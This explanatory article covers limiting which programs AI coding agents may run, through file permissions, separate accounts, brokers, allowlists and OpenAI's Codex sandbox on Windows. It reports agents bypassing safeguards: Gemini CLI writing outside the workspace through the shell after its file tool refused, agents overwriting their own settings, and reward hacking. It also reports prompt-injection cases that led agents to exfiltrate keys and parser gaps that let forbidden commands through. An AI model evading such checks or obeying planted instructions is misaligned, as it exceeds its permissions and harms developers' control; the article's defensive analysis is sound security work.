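# Limiting which programs an AI agent may run

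## What happens when an AI agent runs a program?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, called a harness, that lets it act on a computer. The model only produces text. The harness reads that text, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results to the model. The most familiar agents are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They edit a software project's files, run its tests and issue commands to a shell, the program that starts other programs by name.

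An agent with a shell can start any program that its user account can. On a developer's machine, that includes compilers and test runners, but also tools that delete files, send data over the network or publish software to customers. Execution control is the general term for rules about which programs may start.

### From text to process

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The harness combines its standing instructions, the request and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows in personal assistants that resemble the open-source agent OpenClaw, and coding agents run much the same loop. The model returns a structured reply. The harness extracts the name of a tool and its arguments from the reply, runs the tool,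 appends the output to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit. For a shell tool, the argument is the command, written as a line of text.

The harness may first check the command against its permission rules. If the command passes, the harness sends it to an ordinary system shell, which reads it again. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found this arrangement in all eight production coding agents it examined.

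The shell works out which file the command names. On Linux, starting that file as a program takes two system calls, which are requests from a running program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The shell first calls fork to make a copy of itself, known as a child process. The child then calls execve and names the file. The kernel checks whether the child has permission to execute the file and, if so, replaces the child's code with the new program. The Linux manual page *execve(2)* warns against describing execve as starting a new process. The process keeps its number and most of its other attributes, and only the program inside it changes.

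One attribute a process keeps is its identity, which consists of numeric user and group IDs. A child process receives copies of its parent's IDs, as the manual page *credentials(7)* explains. The harness runs under the developer's account, so the shell, the test runner and anything the test runner starts do too. The kernel also stores each process's parent ID, which gives a partial record of which process started which (process lineage), but the ordinary file-permission check doesn't use it.

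The caller of execve also gives the new program a set of environment variables, and a shell normally passes a copy of its own variables. Developers often keep access keys in these variables. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) counts keeping keys there among the main hazards of a coding agent with a shell, because every command the agent runs then receives the keys, whether or not it needs them.

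A program normally inherits the identity of whoever runs it, but one whose file has the set-user-ID bit runs with the authority of the file's owner instead. Unix systems use this to let ordinary users do a few privileged things. The kernel ignores the bit on scripts. It also ignores the bit for any process with the no_new_privs attribute, so whoever launches an agent can set that attribute first to prevent the agent from gaining authority this way.

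### Accounts, permissions and interpreters

The principal is the identity, usually a user account, that the operating system checks when a process requests access. Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, divided into three sets of three. The bits in each set grant read, write and execute permission. According to the manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses the first set if the caller's user ID matches the file's owner, the second if it doesn't but one of the caller's groups matches the file's group, and the third otherwise. The kernel checks only one set, so an owner without execute permission cannot run the file even if everyone else can. The superuser, root, bypasses these checks, except that it can execute a file only if at least one of the file's three execute bits is on.

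Security engineers call this scheme discretionary because a file's owner can change these bits at will. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that the owner cannot loosen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SELinux, which lets administrators set which system calls processes on a company's Linux machines may make. The difference matters for an agent running under the developer's account, because its processes count as the owner of the developer's files. If the developer removes the execute bit from one of those files, the agent can put it back.

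The execute bit also doesn't fully control which scripts can run. An interpreter, which is a program such as a shell or Python, runs a script by reading the file and carrying out the instructions in it. If the script has execute permission and its first line names an interpreter after the characters "#!", the kernel starts that interpreter and passes it the script. Someone can also start the interpreter directly and give the script's name as an argument. The kernel then checks execute permission only on the interpreter, and the script need only be readable.

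The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes a facility meant to apply the same rules to a script whether it is run directly or through an interpreter. The interpreter can check with the kernel whether the file would be allowed to execute, and refuse to run it if not. This works only if the interpreter makes the check and acts on the result, and under the default settings it runs the script even when the check fails.

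### An agent that may test but not deploy

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent work in a repository, a directory that holds a project's source files and their history. The agent may edit the repository and run its tests, which are Python files. It may not run "deploy", a program stored outside the repository that publishes the current version of the software to live servers, because the developer wants to read the changes before customers get them.

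An access matrix is the standard way to write down such a policy. The idea goes back to Butler Lampson's work around 1970, including *Protection* (1971), which drew abstract models of protection from existing systems. Monmouth University's *Operating Systems Lecture Notes* define the matrix as having a row for each protection domain, a column for each object, and in each cell the operations that a process in that domain may perform on that object. The developer's policy looks like this, with principals as the rows and files as the columns.

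| Principal | Source and test files | Python interpreter | "deploy" | Harness settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | read, write | read, write, execute | read, write, execute | read, write |
| Developer | read, write | read, execute | read, write, execute | read, write |
| Agent | read, write | read, execute | none | read |

Running the tests takes two rights, execute on Python and read on the test files, because no single cell grants a right to "run the tests". The agent can also write the test files, so its row lets it run any Python program it writes. This is how a helper script can get around the empty cell under "deploy".

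The larger problem is that on a typical installation the agent has no account, so the bottom row does not exist. When one of the agent's processes tries to execute "deploy", the kernel finds the developer's user ID, applies the developer's row and starts the program. The prohibition then depends on whatever other checks are applied between the model's text and the kernel.

The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates the matrix, which is a specification, from the part that enforces it, usually called the reference monitor. Anderson (1972) set the standard criteria for judging a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a study for the US Air Force. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply these three criteria to agents in *Ring-0 by Default*. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, so that every relevant access goes through it. The programs it governs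 must be unable to modify it. It must also be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. Christodorescu and colleagues add to the first criterion that the monitor should check each request afresh rather than rely on an earlier approval, because the conditions behind that approval may have changed.

An instruction to the agent such as "never run deploy" cannot reliably stop it from running that program, as Li and colleagues argue. The model may not follow the instruction, and text from a web page or a source file reaches the model through the same input and can override the instruction. Nobody can inspect a neural network and confirm that the model will always obey. The instruction may still make the agent run the program less often. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases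 where it fails.

### Where a check can sit

That leaves the harness, the operating system and a person. They have very different information to go on.

Before a command runs, the harness has the developer's request, the conversation so far and the exact text of the command. It can distinguish "run the tests" from "publish the release" when the command makes the difference plain. Once the shell has started, the harness can't observe or control what happens unless the operating system reports back or confines the process. Its checks also tend to apply only to individual tools. Li and colleagues tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool refused to write outside the workspace, the directory in which the agent is meant to work, even in the mode that skips approvals. In all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, and in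 four of them it did so after the file tool had refused.

An agent can sometimes alter its own harness. With approvals off, all three agents could overwrite their own settings files, though the experiment did not establish that the products would then adopt the new settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which the changed settings did take effect. Planted instructions led Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, to alter its own configuration so that unauthorised commands ran on the developer's machine. This is why the matrix includes the last column.

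The kernel handles every execve call, no matter which program makes it or how many processes lie between that program and the harness, so rewording a command doesn't avoid this step. But the kernel has only the file, the arguments and the caller's IDs. It has no record of the task, and it cannot distinguish the agent from the developer if they share an account. It also doesn't follow the instructions inside a script, only the system calls that result. Most of the stronger measures, including sandboxes, give the kernel more information for deciding what to allow.

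The person approving a command knows things that are not on the machine, such as whether a release is due today. But an approval prompt usually shows a command, which is a poor guide to its effects. *Flowsh* (2026) criticises approval as a defence mainly because what even a simple shell command does depends on the context in which it runs. For example, the command that runs the tests looks the same after someone adds a call to "deploy" to a test file. Pirch and colleagues add that people tire of approving and begin to grant more than they should.

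### How "deploy" could run anyway

An agent may run a program it shouldn't even when no attacker is involved. The model may misread "ship the fix" as an order to publish, or decide that deploying the fix is the quickest way to test it. The Gemini CLI runs are a mild example, since nobody had planted anything and the model took another route after a refusal. Christodorescu and colleagues also mention that agents may try to evade a security policy because they tend to reward hack, that is, to pursue the measured goal by means its designers did not intend.

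The second cause is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that the agent will read. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes a scenario in which a repository's README file suggests shell commands as part of analysing the code. The agent runs them, they inherit the access keys from the environment, and the keys leave the machine without any software malfunctioning. Christodorescu and colleagues collect real cases, including a similar one in which a prompt hidden in a code file got Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through a network utility that the harness allowed without requiring approval.

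In the third case, the model does nothing unusual. Someone has tampered with a test file or a build step in the repository. When the developer asks for the tests, the agent runs them, and the altered code starts "deploy". Pirch and colleagues describe a similar attack on assistants, in which a malicious add-on overwrites a helper script or substitutes its own version of a trusted tool, so the agent runs the add-on's code under a familiar name.

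*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces several such failures to one root problem: agents use real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. It argues that better detection can make these failures rarer, but that only explicit limits on authority address the root problem. Tampered code strengthens the argument because the model's judgement may be sound in that case. Better training would help with the first cause and somewhat with the second, and a harness rule against the word "deploy" would stop the plain versions of both, but neither would help with the altered test file. A kernel rule would treat all three alike if the agent had a row of its own for the rule to apply to.

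### How far current agents are from least privilege

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They also wanted lack of access to be the default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents routinely do the opposite, because they have access to the operator's files, credentials and network as soon as they are installed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) observes that most agents receive a tool's full permissions when access to a few project files would be enough. Both are general observations, not backed by counts.

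Li and colleagues took 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They found 11 present in essentially the same form and 65 missing. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and design analysis. Experiments covered only 25 mechanisms, on three products with one model and no person at the keyboard. Of those 25 verdicts, 16 held up, 7 needed refining and 2 changed from "missing" to "present but poorly enforced". The count also gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege separation. The term "ring 0", the processor's most privileged level, overstates an agent's privilege if taken literally, because an agent running under a developer's account has the developer's authority, which normally falls well short of the kernel's.

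In all 45 runs in which an agent started a sub-agent, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. Under every harness, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, including access keys. However, Codex CLI's default mode runs commands in a kernel-enforced sandbox and Claude Code's asks for approval, so the results showing the broadest access apply when a user has turned those protections off.

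Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw-style assistants but not coding agents, because they considered coding agents' environments and privilege boundaries more tightly controlled. All 16 of their attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, a rewrite designed mainly for security. Many assistants of this type keep the model, tools and file access in one trust domain. Li and colleagues' results suggest that coding agents have stronger outer boundaries but similarly little separation between their internal parts.

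Part of the reason is that least privilege assumes the job is known in advance. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can check that list against the app's fixed code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such list or fixed code, only a request in ordinary language that may change with the next message. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* proposes deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test does not also get write access to the release pipeline, but deriving them reliably from a request in English remains an open problem. The rule about "deploy" is easier because the developer can name the forbidden program before any task begins. The kernel could enforce that rule today if the agent ran under its own account.

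## Can file ownership and separate accounts limit the agent?

While the agent runs under the developer's account, removing the execute permission from "deploy" won't prevent the agent from running it, because the agent can use the chmod system call to restore the permission on any file the developer owns. According to the Linux man-pages' *chmod(2)*, an unprivileged caller can change a file's permissions if the caller's effective user ID, the one normally used in permission checks, matches the file's owner.

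Removing the permission may still prevent an accident, because an agent that tries to run "deploy" by mistake gets an error and may stop. The agent may instead look for another way to do the same thing, as Gemini CLI did when its file tool blocked a write outside the workspace.

The weakness is much older than AI agents. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), written for the US National Computer Security Center, calls it a fundamental flaw of access control based on identity. On most systems, any program that runs for a user inherits that user's rights. In the guide's example, a user named Doe has a sensitive file that no one else may read. Another user, Drake, writes a useful utility with a hidden function and persuades Doe to run it. Because the utility runs with Doe's identity, the system lets it read the file and copy the contents to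 a place where Drake can read them. The guide concludes that such controls stop honest users from browsing and prevent accidents, but cannot stop someone determined to get in.

A coding agent is in much the same position as Drake's utility, but it needs no hidden function because a planted instruction can redirect it after it starts.

### Programs that the administrator owns

An administrator can fix the chmod problem by making root the owner of "deploy", creating a group, "release", for the people who may publish, and giving execute permission to that group and no permissions to everyone else. The agent's processes then no longer match the owner, so their attempts to change the permissions fail. The directory that holds "deploy" needs the same protection. On Unix, deleting or renaming a file ordinarily requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself, so a process that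 can write to the directory can replace "deploy" with a different program of the same name. The administrator should also withhold read permission, because an agent that can read a program can copy it to a directory where the agent has write permission.

These steps protect the file, but they don't separate the agent from the developer. The developer must belong to "release" to publish anything, and the agent's processes inherit the developer's user ID and groups. If the administrator removes the developer from the group, neither can publish.

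Trusted path execution applies the idea of administrator ownership to all programs at once. The kernel runs a program only if it is in a directory that ordinary users cannot write to. *Hardening OpenBSD for Multiuser Environments* (1998), by a programmer who signed as route, added such a rule to the OpenBSD kernel. Before each execve call goes ahead, the modified kernel checks the directory that contains the file. If root owns the directory and neither its group nor other users can write to it, the program may run. Otherwise, the kernel allows the call only if the caller is on a list of trusted users.

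Brown (2017), in *Add Trusted Path Execution as a stackable LSM*, proposed a similar module for Linux. It uses a trusted group instead of a list of users, and an administrator can invert the setting so that the restrictions apply only to one untrusted group. That option would suit a machine where only the agent needs restricting, provided the agent has an account to put in the group. The module also checks files that a process loads into memory as code, including shared libraries. The OpenBSD version instead ignored two environment variables that make programs load extra libraries.

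Brown's code is a little weaker than its description. The module is supposed to block any file that a user other than root can write. The code checks the directory's owner and permissions and whether everyone can write to the file, but not who owns the file. A program the agent owns would therefore pass if someone had put it in a trusted directory.

Trusted path execution can't fully enforce the developer's policy, because it lets the agent run "deploy", which is in a trusted directory. The rule would stop a copy in the workspace, but only ordinary permissions can stop the original. Python is in a trusted directory too, so the agent can run the project's tests and any other Python program it writes. Brown and route both acknowledged this gap. To close it, route considered restricting interpreters to a trusted group or moving them out of the trusted directories. Neither would work for shells,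 which every user needs, and the only real solution route saw was to modify the shells themselves. Brown wrote that the module was no replacement for mandatory access control systems such as SELinux.

How much this rule hinders the agent depends on the programming language. In a C project, building the tests produces new executable files in the workspace, which the kernel would refuse to run. The rule would hardly affect work on a Python project, but it would also provide little protection there.

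### An account for the agent

The matrix in the previous section had a row for the agent, but a typical installation has no separate account for it. The administrator can add an account named "agent", give it write access to the repository and leave it out of "release". The harness can keep running as the developer, as long as it starts every command under the new account. The developer then owns the harness's settings file, and the agent's commands can't alter it.

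When a command tries to start "deploy", the kernel now applies the permissions for everyone else and refuses. A helper script or a tampered test file can't start it either, because both also run under the agent's user ID.

On an ordinary Linux machine, even a new account can be used to run most of the programs in the system directories, so the agent loses only what someone has deliberately withheld. Permission bits are also a clumsy way to withhold access. As Jordan pointed out, they cannot conveniently allow or refuse a single user, and creating a group for every combination of users soon becomes unrealistic. Access control lists solve this by giving each file a list of users and groups, each with its own rights. Windows uses such lists throughout, and Linux supports them on its common filesystems.

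Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview for Windows 11 in which each agent works under its own account. The feature is off until an administrator enables it. An agent can then request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents and Downloads, and in later preview builds the user can allow or refuse this for each agent. But the account can also access any folder that is open to all authenticated users, and by default it can use every application installed for all users. If "deploy" were installed that way, the agent could run it until someone reinstalled it for particular users only.

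Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which lets developers choose how strongly to isolate an agent. The system had reached general availability by October, according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026). One option, session isolation, runs the agent under a separate account, keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, and attributes everything it does to that account. For coding agents, Microsoft recommends process isolation, a lighter option that works within the user's own environment and keeps the tools responsive. GitHub's Copilot CLI uses process isolation.

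A separate account doesn't restrict the agent's code when the developer runs it. If the agent writes a test file and the developer runs the tests from a personal terminal, the file runs with the developer's rights and can start "deploy". This is Jordan's example with the agent in Drake's place. To prevent this, the developer has to run the agent's code under the agent's account too, at least until someone has reviewed it.

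### Lending the agent a single operation

Sometimes a complete refusal is too strict. For instance, the developer may want the agent to be able to publish to a test server but not to the live servers. The agent then needs a small part of another account's authority.

The traditional Unix method is a set-user-ID program, which runs with its owner's authority. For example, an account named "publisher" could own a small set-user-ID program that publishes only to the test server. If an unprivileged process writes to the program's file, the Linux kernel clears the set-user-ID bit, so the altered code no longer gains the owner's authority when it runs.

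The greater danger comes from how the program starts. In an explanation carried by OSnews, Lennart Poettering, the main developer of the Linux service manager systemd, says that unprivileged code starts the privileged program and controls the context it runs in. That context includes environment variables, the current directory and open files. If the publishing program uses an environment variable to find another program it needs, the agent may be able to substitute its own program, which would then run as "publisher". A program tricked into misusing its authority this way is called a confused deputy.

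Programmers also find it hard to switch between user IDs safely. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) found that the system calls for changing user IDs were poorly designed, badly documented and widely misused, which had caused many security vulnerabilities. Mistakes can do the most damage in set-user-ID programs owned by root, such as sudo, the usual tool for running a command as another user. *Rethinking sudo with object capabilities* (2025) objects that all of sudo runs as root, including its policy rules and plug-ins, so a single bug or configuration mistake can give away control of the whole machine.

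A broker avoids the inherited context. It is a separately trusted program, already running under the second account, that performs a fixed set of operations on request. The agent sends it a message and never becomes its parent process, so the broker doesn't inherit the agent's environment variables. In the thread *Poettering announces tool in new systemd version to replace sudo*, Poettering describes run0, a sudo replacement that uses part of this idea. Run0 has no set-user-ID bit and instead has the service manager start the command under the other account.

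*Rethinking sudo with object capabilities* describes an experimental broker called capsudo, using an example close to the developer's problem. Developers need to update a website and reload the service behind it, but should have no other administrative access. A service account owns the site's files and runs two brokers, one to copy files and one to reload the service. Each broker listens on a socket (a communication endpoint) that only the developers' group may use. The service account can't manage services in general, so its reload broker calls a third broker, which runs as root and can manage only that one service. Each step in the chain can pass on some of the authority it received, but can't add to it.

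A broker protects more when it leaves less for the caller to choose. The reload broker fixes the entire command, so the caller can only trigger it, but the copying broker fixes only the program and one option, and the caller supplies the rest. Some options in general-purpose copying tools can start other programs, so this broker may give the caller much more of the service account's authority than intended. For the test server, a safer broker would accept only a version identifier and fix everything else.

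A broker can also enforce conditions that permission bits can't express. Jordan described the general form, a protected subsystem, in which outsiders can reach certain files only by calling designated programs, which can apply any rule a programmer can write. A broker for the live servers could accept only versions that the developer has approved. If the broker's account also holds the only copy of the servers' access key, the agent can't use a copied or rewritten "deploy" to reach them. But the broker shouldn't run build scripts from the agent's repository under the broker's own account, because that would give the agent's code the authority the broker was meant to guard. Jordan similarly warned that a protected subsystem may give only an illusion of security, since a Trojan horse can still compromise its files.

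### OpenAI's sandbox for Codex on Windows

Wiesen (2026), in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains in unusual detail why OpenAI moved Codex's commands to separate accounts. In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to approve nearly every command or let everything run. OpenAI wanted the agent to be able to read almost any file, write only in the workspace and reach the internet only with the user's consent. macOS and Linux had suitable tools for enforcing these limits, but Wiesen considered three tools on Windows and rejected them all.

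AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, provides a real operating-system boundary. But it suits applications whose access needs are known in advance, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task requires. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with stronger isolation and better compatibility. But Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

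Integrity labels looked more promising. Windows gives processes and files a level such as low or medium, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher level than its own. Codex could run at the low level, with only the workspace relabelled as low. But OpenAI wanted to open the workspace only to Codex, and the label would also let any other untrusted software running at the low level write to it.

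The first design used two other Windows features and needed no administrator rights. Windows identifies users, groups and login sessions by security identifiers, or SIDs, and its access control lists refer to these. It also allows synthetic SIDs, which belong to no real user. OpenAI created one called "sandbox-write" and granted it write, execute and delete access to the workspace and any other folders the user had made writable. It explicitly denied the SID write access to several subfolders within those folders, including ".codex" and ".git", which holds the project's history and Git's settings.

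Each command then ran with a write-restricted token. A token is the object that records a process's identity and privileges. When a token is write-restricted, Windows allows a write only if both the token's user and at least one SID on a separate list in the token have permission. The list contained "sandbox-write", the current login session and Everyone. If a command tried to change a file in the developer's Documents folder, the developer would normally have permission, but Windows would still block the write unless the folder also granted write access to one of the three SIDs.

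Including Everyone on that list leaves a gap, because both checks succeed for any folder outside the workspace that everyone can write to. According to *Windows*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex on that system, Codex may warn users about such folders because the sandbox cannot fully protect them.

The second check applies only to writing. If the agent ran "deploy" in this sandbox, Windows would check only whether the developer could run it, and the program would start. The agent can also write a new program in the workspace and run it straight away, because the workspace's SID received both write and execute access. That makes sense for a coding agent, which has to build and test programs.

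Blocking the network was the weak part of the first design. Windows Firewall generally needs administrator rights to set up, so OpenAI changed the commands' environment instead. It pointed the usual proxy settings at a dead address and put dummy versions of two remote-access programs where the shell would find them first. This kept many ordinary tools off the network, but a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. Wiesen notes that harmless programs would do this as well as malicious ones.

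Even with administrator rights, no firewall rule could have singled out the agent's commands. Windows Firewall can't match a rule to a synthetic SID on a token's restricted list. A rule for the Codex program wouldn't apply to the Git and Python processes it starts, a rule for Python would block all the developer's other Python programs, and a rule for the user would cut off the developer entirely. Blocking the port used for web traffic would also affect the developer's programs, when the aim was to block all network access for the agent's processes only.

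OpenAI therefore accepted the need for administrator rights. The current design creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and a firewall rule that blocks all outbound connections from the first. Commands still run with write-restricted tokens, but the tokens now belong to one of these accounts instead of the developer. If the offline account had permission to run "deploy", the program could still start, but it couldn't reach the live servers. An administrator could also deny both accounts permission to run "deploy", which would have been impossible while commands ran as the developer.

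By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder, so many commands would have failed under the new accounts. OpenAI's setup program therefore grants the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and other common folders. This lets the commands work but gives up some of the secrecy that a separate account would normally provide. The agent can still read an access key stored in a readable file, which makes the firewall rule more important.

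Starting the commands was also harder, because the main Codex program runs as the developer and couldn't reliably start a Windows process with another user's restricted token. OpenAI added a small program, the command runner, which Codex starts under a sandbox account. The runner then creates the restricted token and starts the command.

Wiesen explains these choices clearly but reports no tests of how well the finished sandbox resists attack. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex falls back to the first, weaker design when it can't complete the setup for the stronger one, for example because company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall changes.

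### One account, many programs

Codex uses two accounts because the firewall had to distinguish between processes, and the only workable way to do that was by user account. Each further distinction makes this method more cumbersome. If OpenAI also wanted to let only some commands read the developer's access keys, it would need four accounts to cover every combination.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes another way to tell the developer and the agent apart. The agent runs in the user's own session, and Windows can tag its processes and tokens so that security staff can see which actions came from the agent. Restricting what a tagged process may do requires further controls.

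File ownership and separate accounts can enforce a rule such as "the developer may run 'deploy' and the agent may not". They can't allow the agent's release tool to run 'deploy' while blocking its test runner if both programs run under the agent's account. Both have the same user ID, so the kernel treats them alike under ordinary permissions. Jordan suggested giving each process its own small domain containing only the objects it needs. Type enforcement, a form of mandatory access control, can base its decisions on the program as well as the user.

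## What can a list of permitted commands decide?

A list of permitted commands can distinguish between programs that run under the same account, because each entry names a program or a command. An allowlist lists what may run, and the system refuses everything else or refers it to someone to decide. A denylist lists what may not run, and the system permits everything else.

A denylist allows programs nobody thought of, while an allowlist blocks them. If a denylist contains only "deploy", the agent can still use any other program that can reach the live servers. An agent limited to an allowlist of the usual tools can't use a new code formatter until someone adds it.

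Harnesses often mix the two approaches. The research harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) refuses a short list of destructive commands, including forced recursive deletion, anything run through sudo, and pushes to a remote repository. Everything else goes through an approval step, so "deploy" would too.

### Naming a program by text, path, hash or signer

An entry in the list can identify a program by the text of the command, the file's path, a cryptographic hash of the file's contents, or the publisher that signed the file. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different value. A digital signature lets the system check who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

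| Entry names | Changes that break the match | Changes that don't | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | Different spelling or order of words | Replacing the program with another of the same name | New entries for new commands and options |
| Path | Moving or renaming the file | Altering the file's contents | Little, if the directory stays protected |
| Hash | Any alteration, including an update | Moving, renaming or copying the file | A new entry for every version |
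| Signer | Altering the file, or a change of signing certificate | Updates signed with the same certificate | New entries when certificates change |

A rule that stops matching when a program changes is safer on an allowlist than on a denylist. An allowlist that names a program by its hash blocks any altered version, but a denylist that names "deploy" by its hash lets the next release run, as well as a slightly altered copy. NCSC New Zealand's *Critical Controls* calls the hash the strongest condition for a rule, but that advice concerns allowlists. None of the four methods reliably blocks a program that the agent can copy and alter, which is another reason to withhold read permission on "deploy".

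*GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, a record in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's optional allowlist on macOS. An entry that gave only a program's name, not its path, also matched a local program of the same name. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a bare name now matches only when the system finds the program through its standard search directories. A user who wants to trust one particular copy can enter its path.

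Operating systems have long supported such lists under the name application control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts rules that identify programs by hash, publisher or path, if publisher rules also name the product and file permissions protect the paths. It rejects rules based on file names or other easily changed attributes, and wants organisations to validate their rules at least once a year.

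Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* shows how an administrator might combine several methods. (Microsoft now calls the feature App Control for Business.) In its example, a group of servers runs software from known suppliers and one unsigned program written in-house. The administrator permits the suppliers' software by publisher and the in-house program by hash. Each new version of the in-house program needs a new rule, but updates from the suppliers don't. The administrator first runs the policy in audit mode, which logs what it would have blocked, and adds any missing rules before enforcing it.

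By default, Windows applies a path rule only if non-administrators can't write to the path. Microsoft still considers path rules weaker than signer rules because permissions can change.

On Linux, the fapolicyd service can allow or block programs based on their path, hash, file type or trust. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* explains that a program counts as trusted if the system's package manager installed it. Package updates refresh the list of trusted programs automatically, but software from elsewhere needs custom rules. By default, fapolicyd doesn't check whether a trusted file's contents have changed, so trust works much like a path rule.

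Administrators can turn on one of three integrity checks. Comparing file sizes is fast, but an attacker can alter a file without changing its size. Comparing SHA-256 hashes is more secure but slows the system. The third check uses the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can store a hash alongside each file. This requires extra data fields that every filesystem holding programs must support. Oracle's *About the Trust Database* says integrity checks can stop someone from replacing a trusted file, but recommends leaving them off because they increase the risk of the system locking up.

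Application control is a poor fit for much of what a coding agent does. Like trusted path execution, it works poorly for C projects, because every build produces unsigned programs with new hashes. Rules about files also can't distinguish "git status", which lists changes, from "git push", which sends commits to a server, because both run the same Git program. Harnesses therefore usually match the text of the command, including its arguments.

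### How Codex applies its rules

OpenAI's *Rules* documents how Codex matches commands against rules, a feature OpenAI still labels experimental. Each rule has a pattern, which is a list of words, and a decision: "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". Codex also treats a command as a list, with the program's name followed by its arguments. A rule matches if the command begins with the pattern's words in the same order. The pattern can give alternatives for a position, so one rule can cover both "view" and "list".

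When several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest decision. "Forbidden" overrides "prompt", which asks the user each time, and "prompt" overrides "allow". Windows application control likewise processes its deny rules before its allow rules. By contrast, Li found in the ParseGap tests of eight coding agents that a user's allow rule could override a stricter decision in Qwen Code. Qwen Code correctly detected that some commands contained another command, which should have led it to ask the user, but a rule allowing the outer command overrode that decision.

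In Codex, "allow" means the command runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits on writing and network access don't apply. A command that matches no rule can still run inside the sandbox under the usual approval settings. The rules are therefore closer to a list of exceptions than to an ordinary allowlist, and OpenAI recommends them for workflows that need a specific exception. If a rule doesn't specify a decision, Codex defaults to "allow".

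Suppose the developer writes three rules that allow "git status", prompt for "git push" and forbid "deploy". The agent proposes "git status --short". Codex compares the first two words with the first rule, finds a match and runs the command outside the sandbox. If the agent had put an option between "git" and "status", the rule wouldn't have matched and the command would have stayed in the sandbox. That does little harm when the missed rule is an "allow" rule, but missing a "prompt" or "forbidden" rule removes a restriction the developer wanted.

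Suppose the agent proposes "git status && deploy", which runs "deploy" if the first command succeeds. The line contains only plain words and a simple operator, so Codex splits it and checks each command against its rules separately. The first matches an "allow" rule and the second a "forbidden" rule, so Codex blocks the whole line. Codex also splits such lines when the commands are joined by a semicolon, a pipe or "||", which runs the second command only if the first fails.

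Codex doesn't split lines that use more complicated shell features, such as variables, wildcards, loops, redirection of output to a file, or substitution, which inserts one command's output into another. For example, it treats the harmless line "git status > status.txt" as a single call to the shell, with the entire line as an argument. The command Codex checks then begins with "bash" instead of "git", so the rule for "git status" doesn't match and the line gets no exemption from the sandbox.

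OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for "allow" rules. But the documented procedure implies that a "forbidden" rule for "deploy" wouldn't match an unsplit line either. The sandbox and the approval settings would then have to stop the program.

Codex helps people who write rules avoid mistakes. They can attach examples that should or shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule. A separate command shows how the rules would apply to a given command line. Codex may also propose a new rule when the agent asks to run something outside the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to review the proposed prefix carefully, since a short one can cover far more than the command the agent asked to run. For example, a rule that allowed everything beginning with "git" would allow pushing commits as well as listing changes.

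An "allow" rule can remove much of a sandbox's protection. Li's tests included 55 commands that misused ordinary inspection programs to change files or start other programs. In Codex's read-only sandbox, none made a lasting change to a file. When Li added rules allowing the inspection programs, Codex approved 39 of the commands, which exempted them from the sandbox even though read-only mode was still selected. In live sessions with two models, all ten attempts of this kind succeeded.

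Li classifies this as a defect. OpenAI documents that allowed commands run outside the sandbox, but a developer could easily expect read-only mode to restrict them anyway. That developer would be safer with no "allow" rules. An "allow" rule in Codex makes sense only for a command the developer would trust with full access to the account.

### Two readings of one command

A harness that checks text has to identify the commands in it. If the shell splits the text into commands differently, the harness can approve a harmless command while the shell runs a different one.

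To find such disagreements, Li passed each test command to the agent's unmodified checker and also ran it in Bash, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container. Monitoring software recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose recorded effects broke the policy. Li traced the violations to 17 root causes, seven of which were differences in parsing. One of these differences was in an open-source parser that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use. It kept both agents from detecting a second command, so even a rule explicitly forbidding it had no effect.

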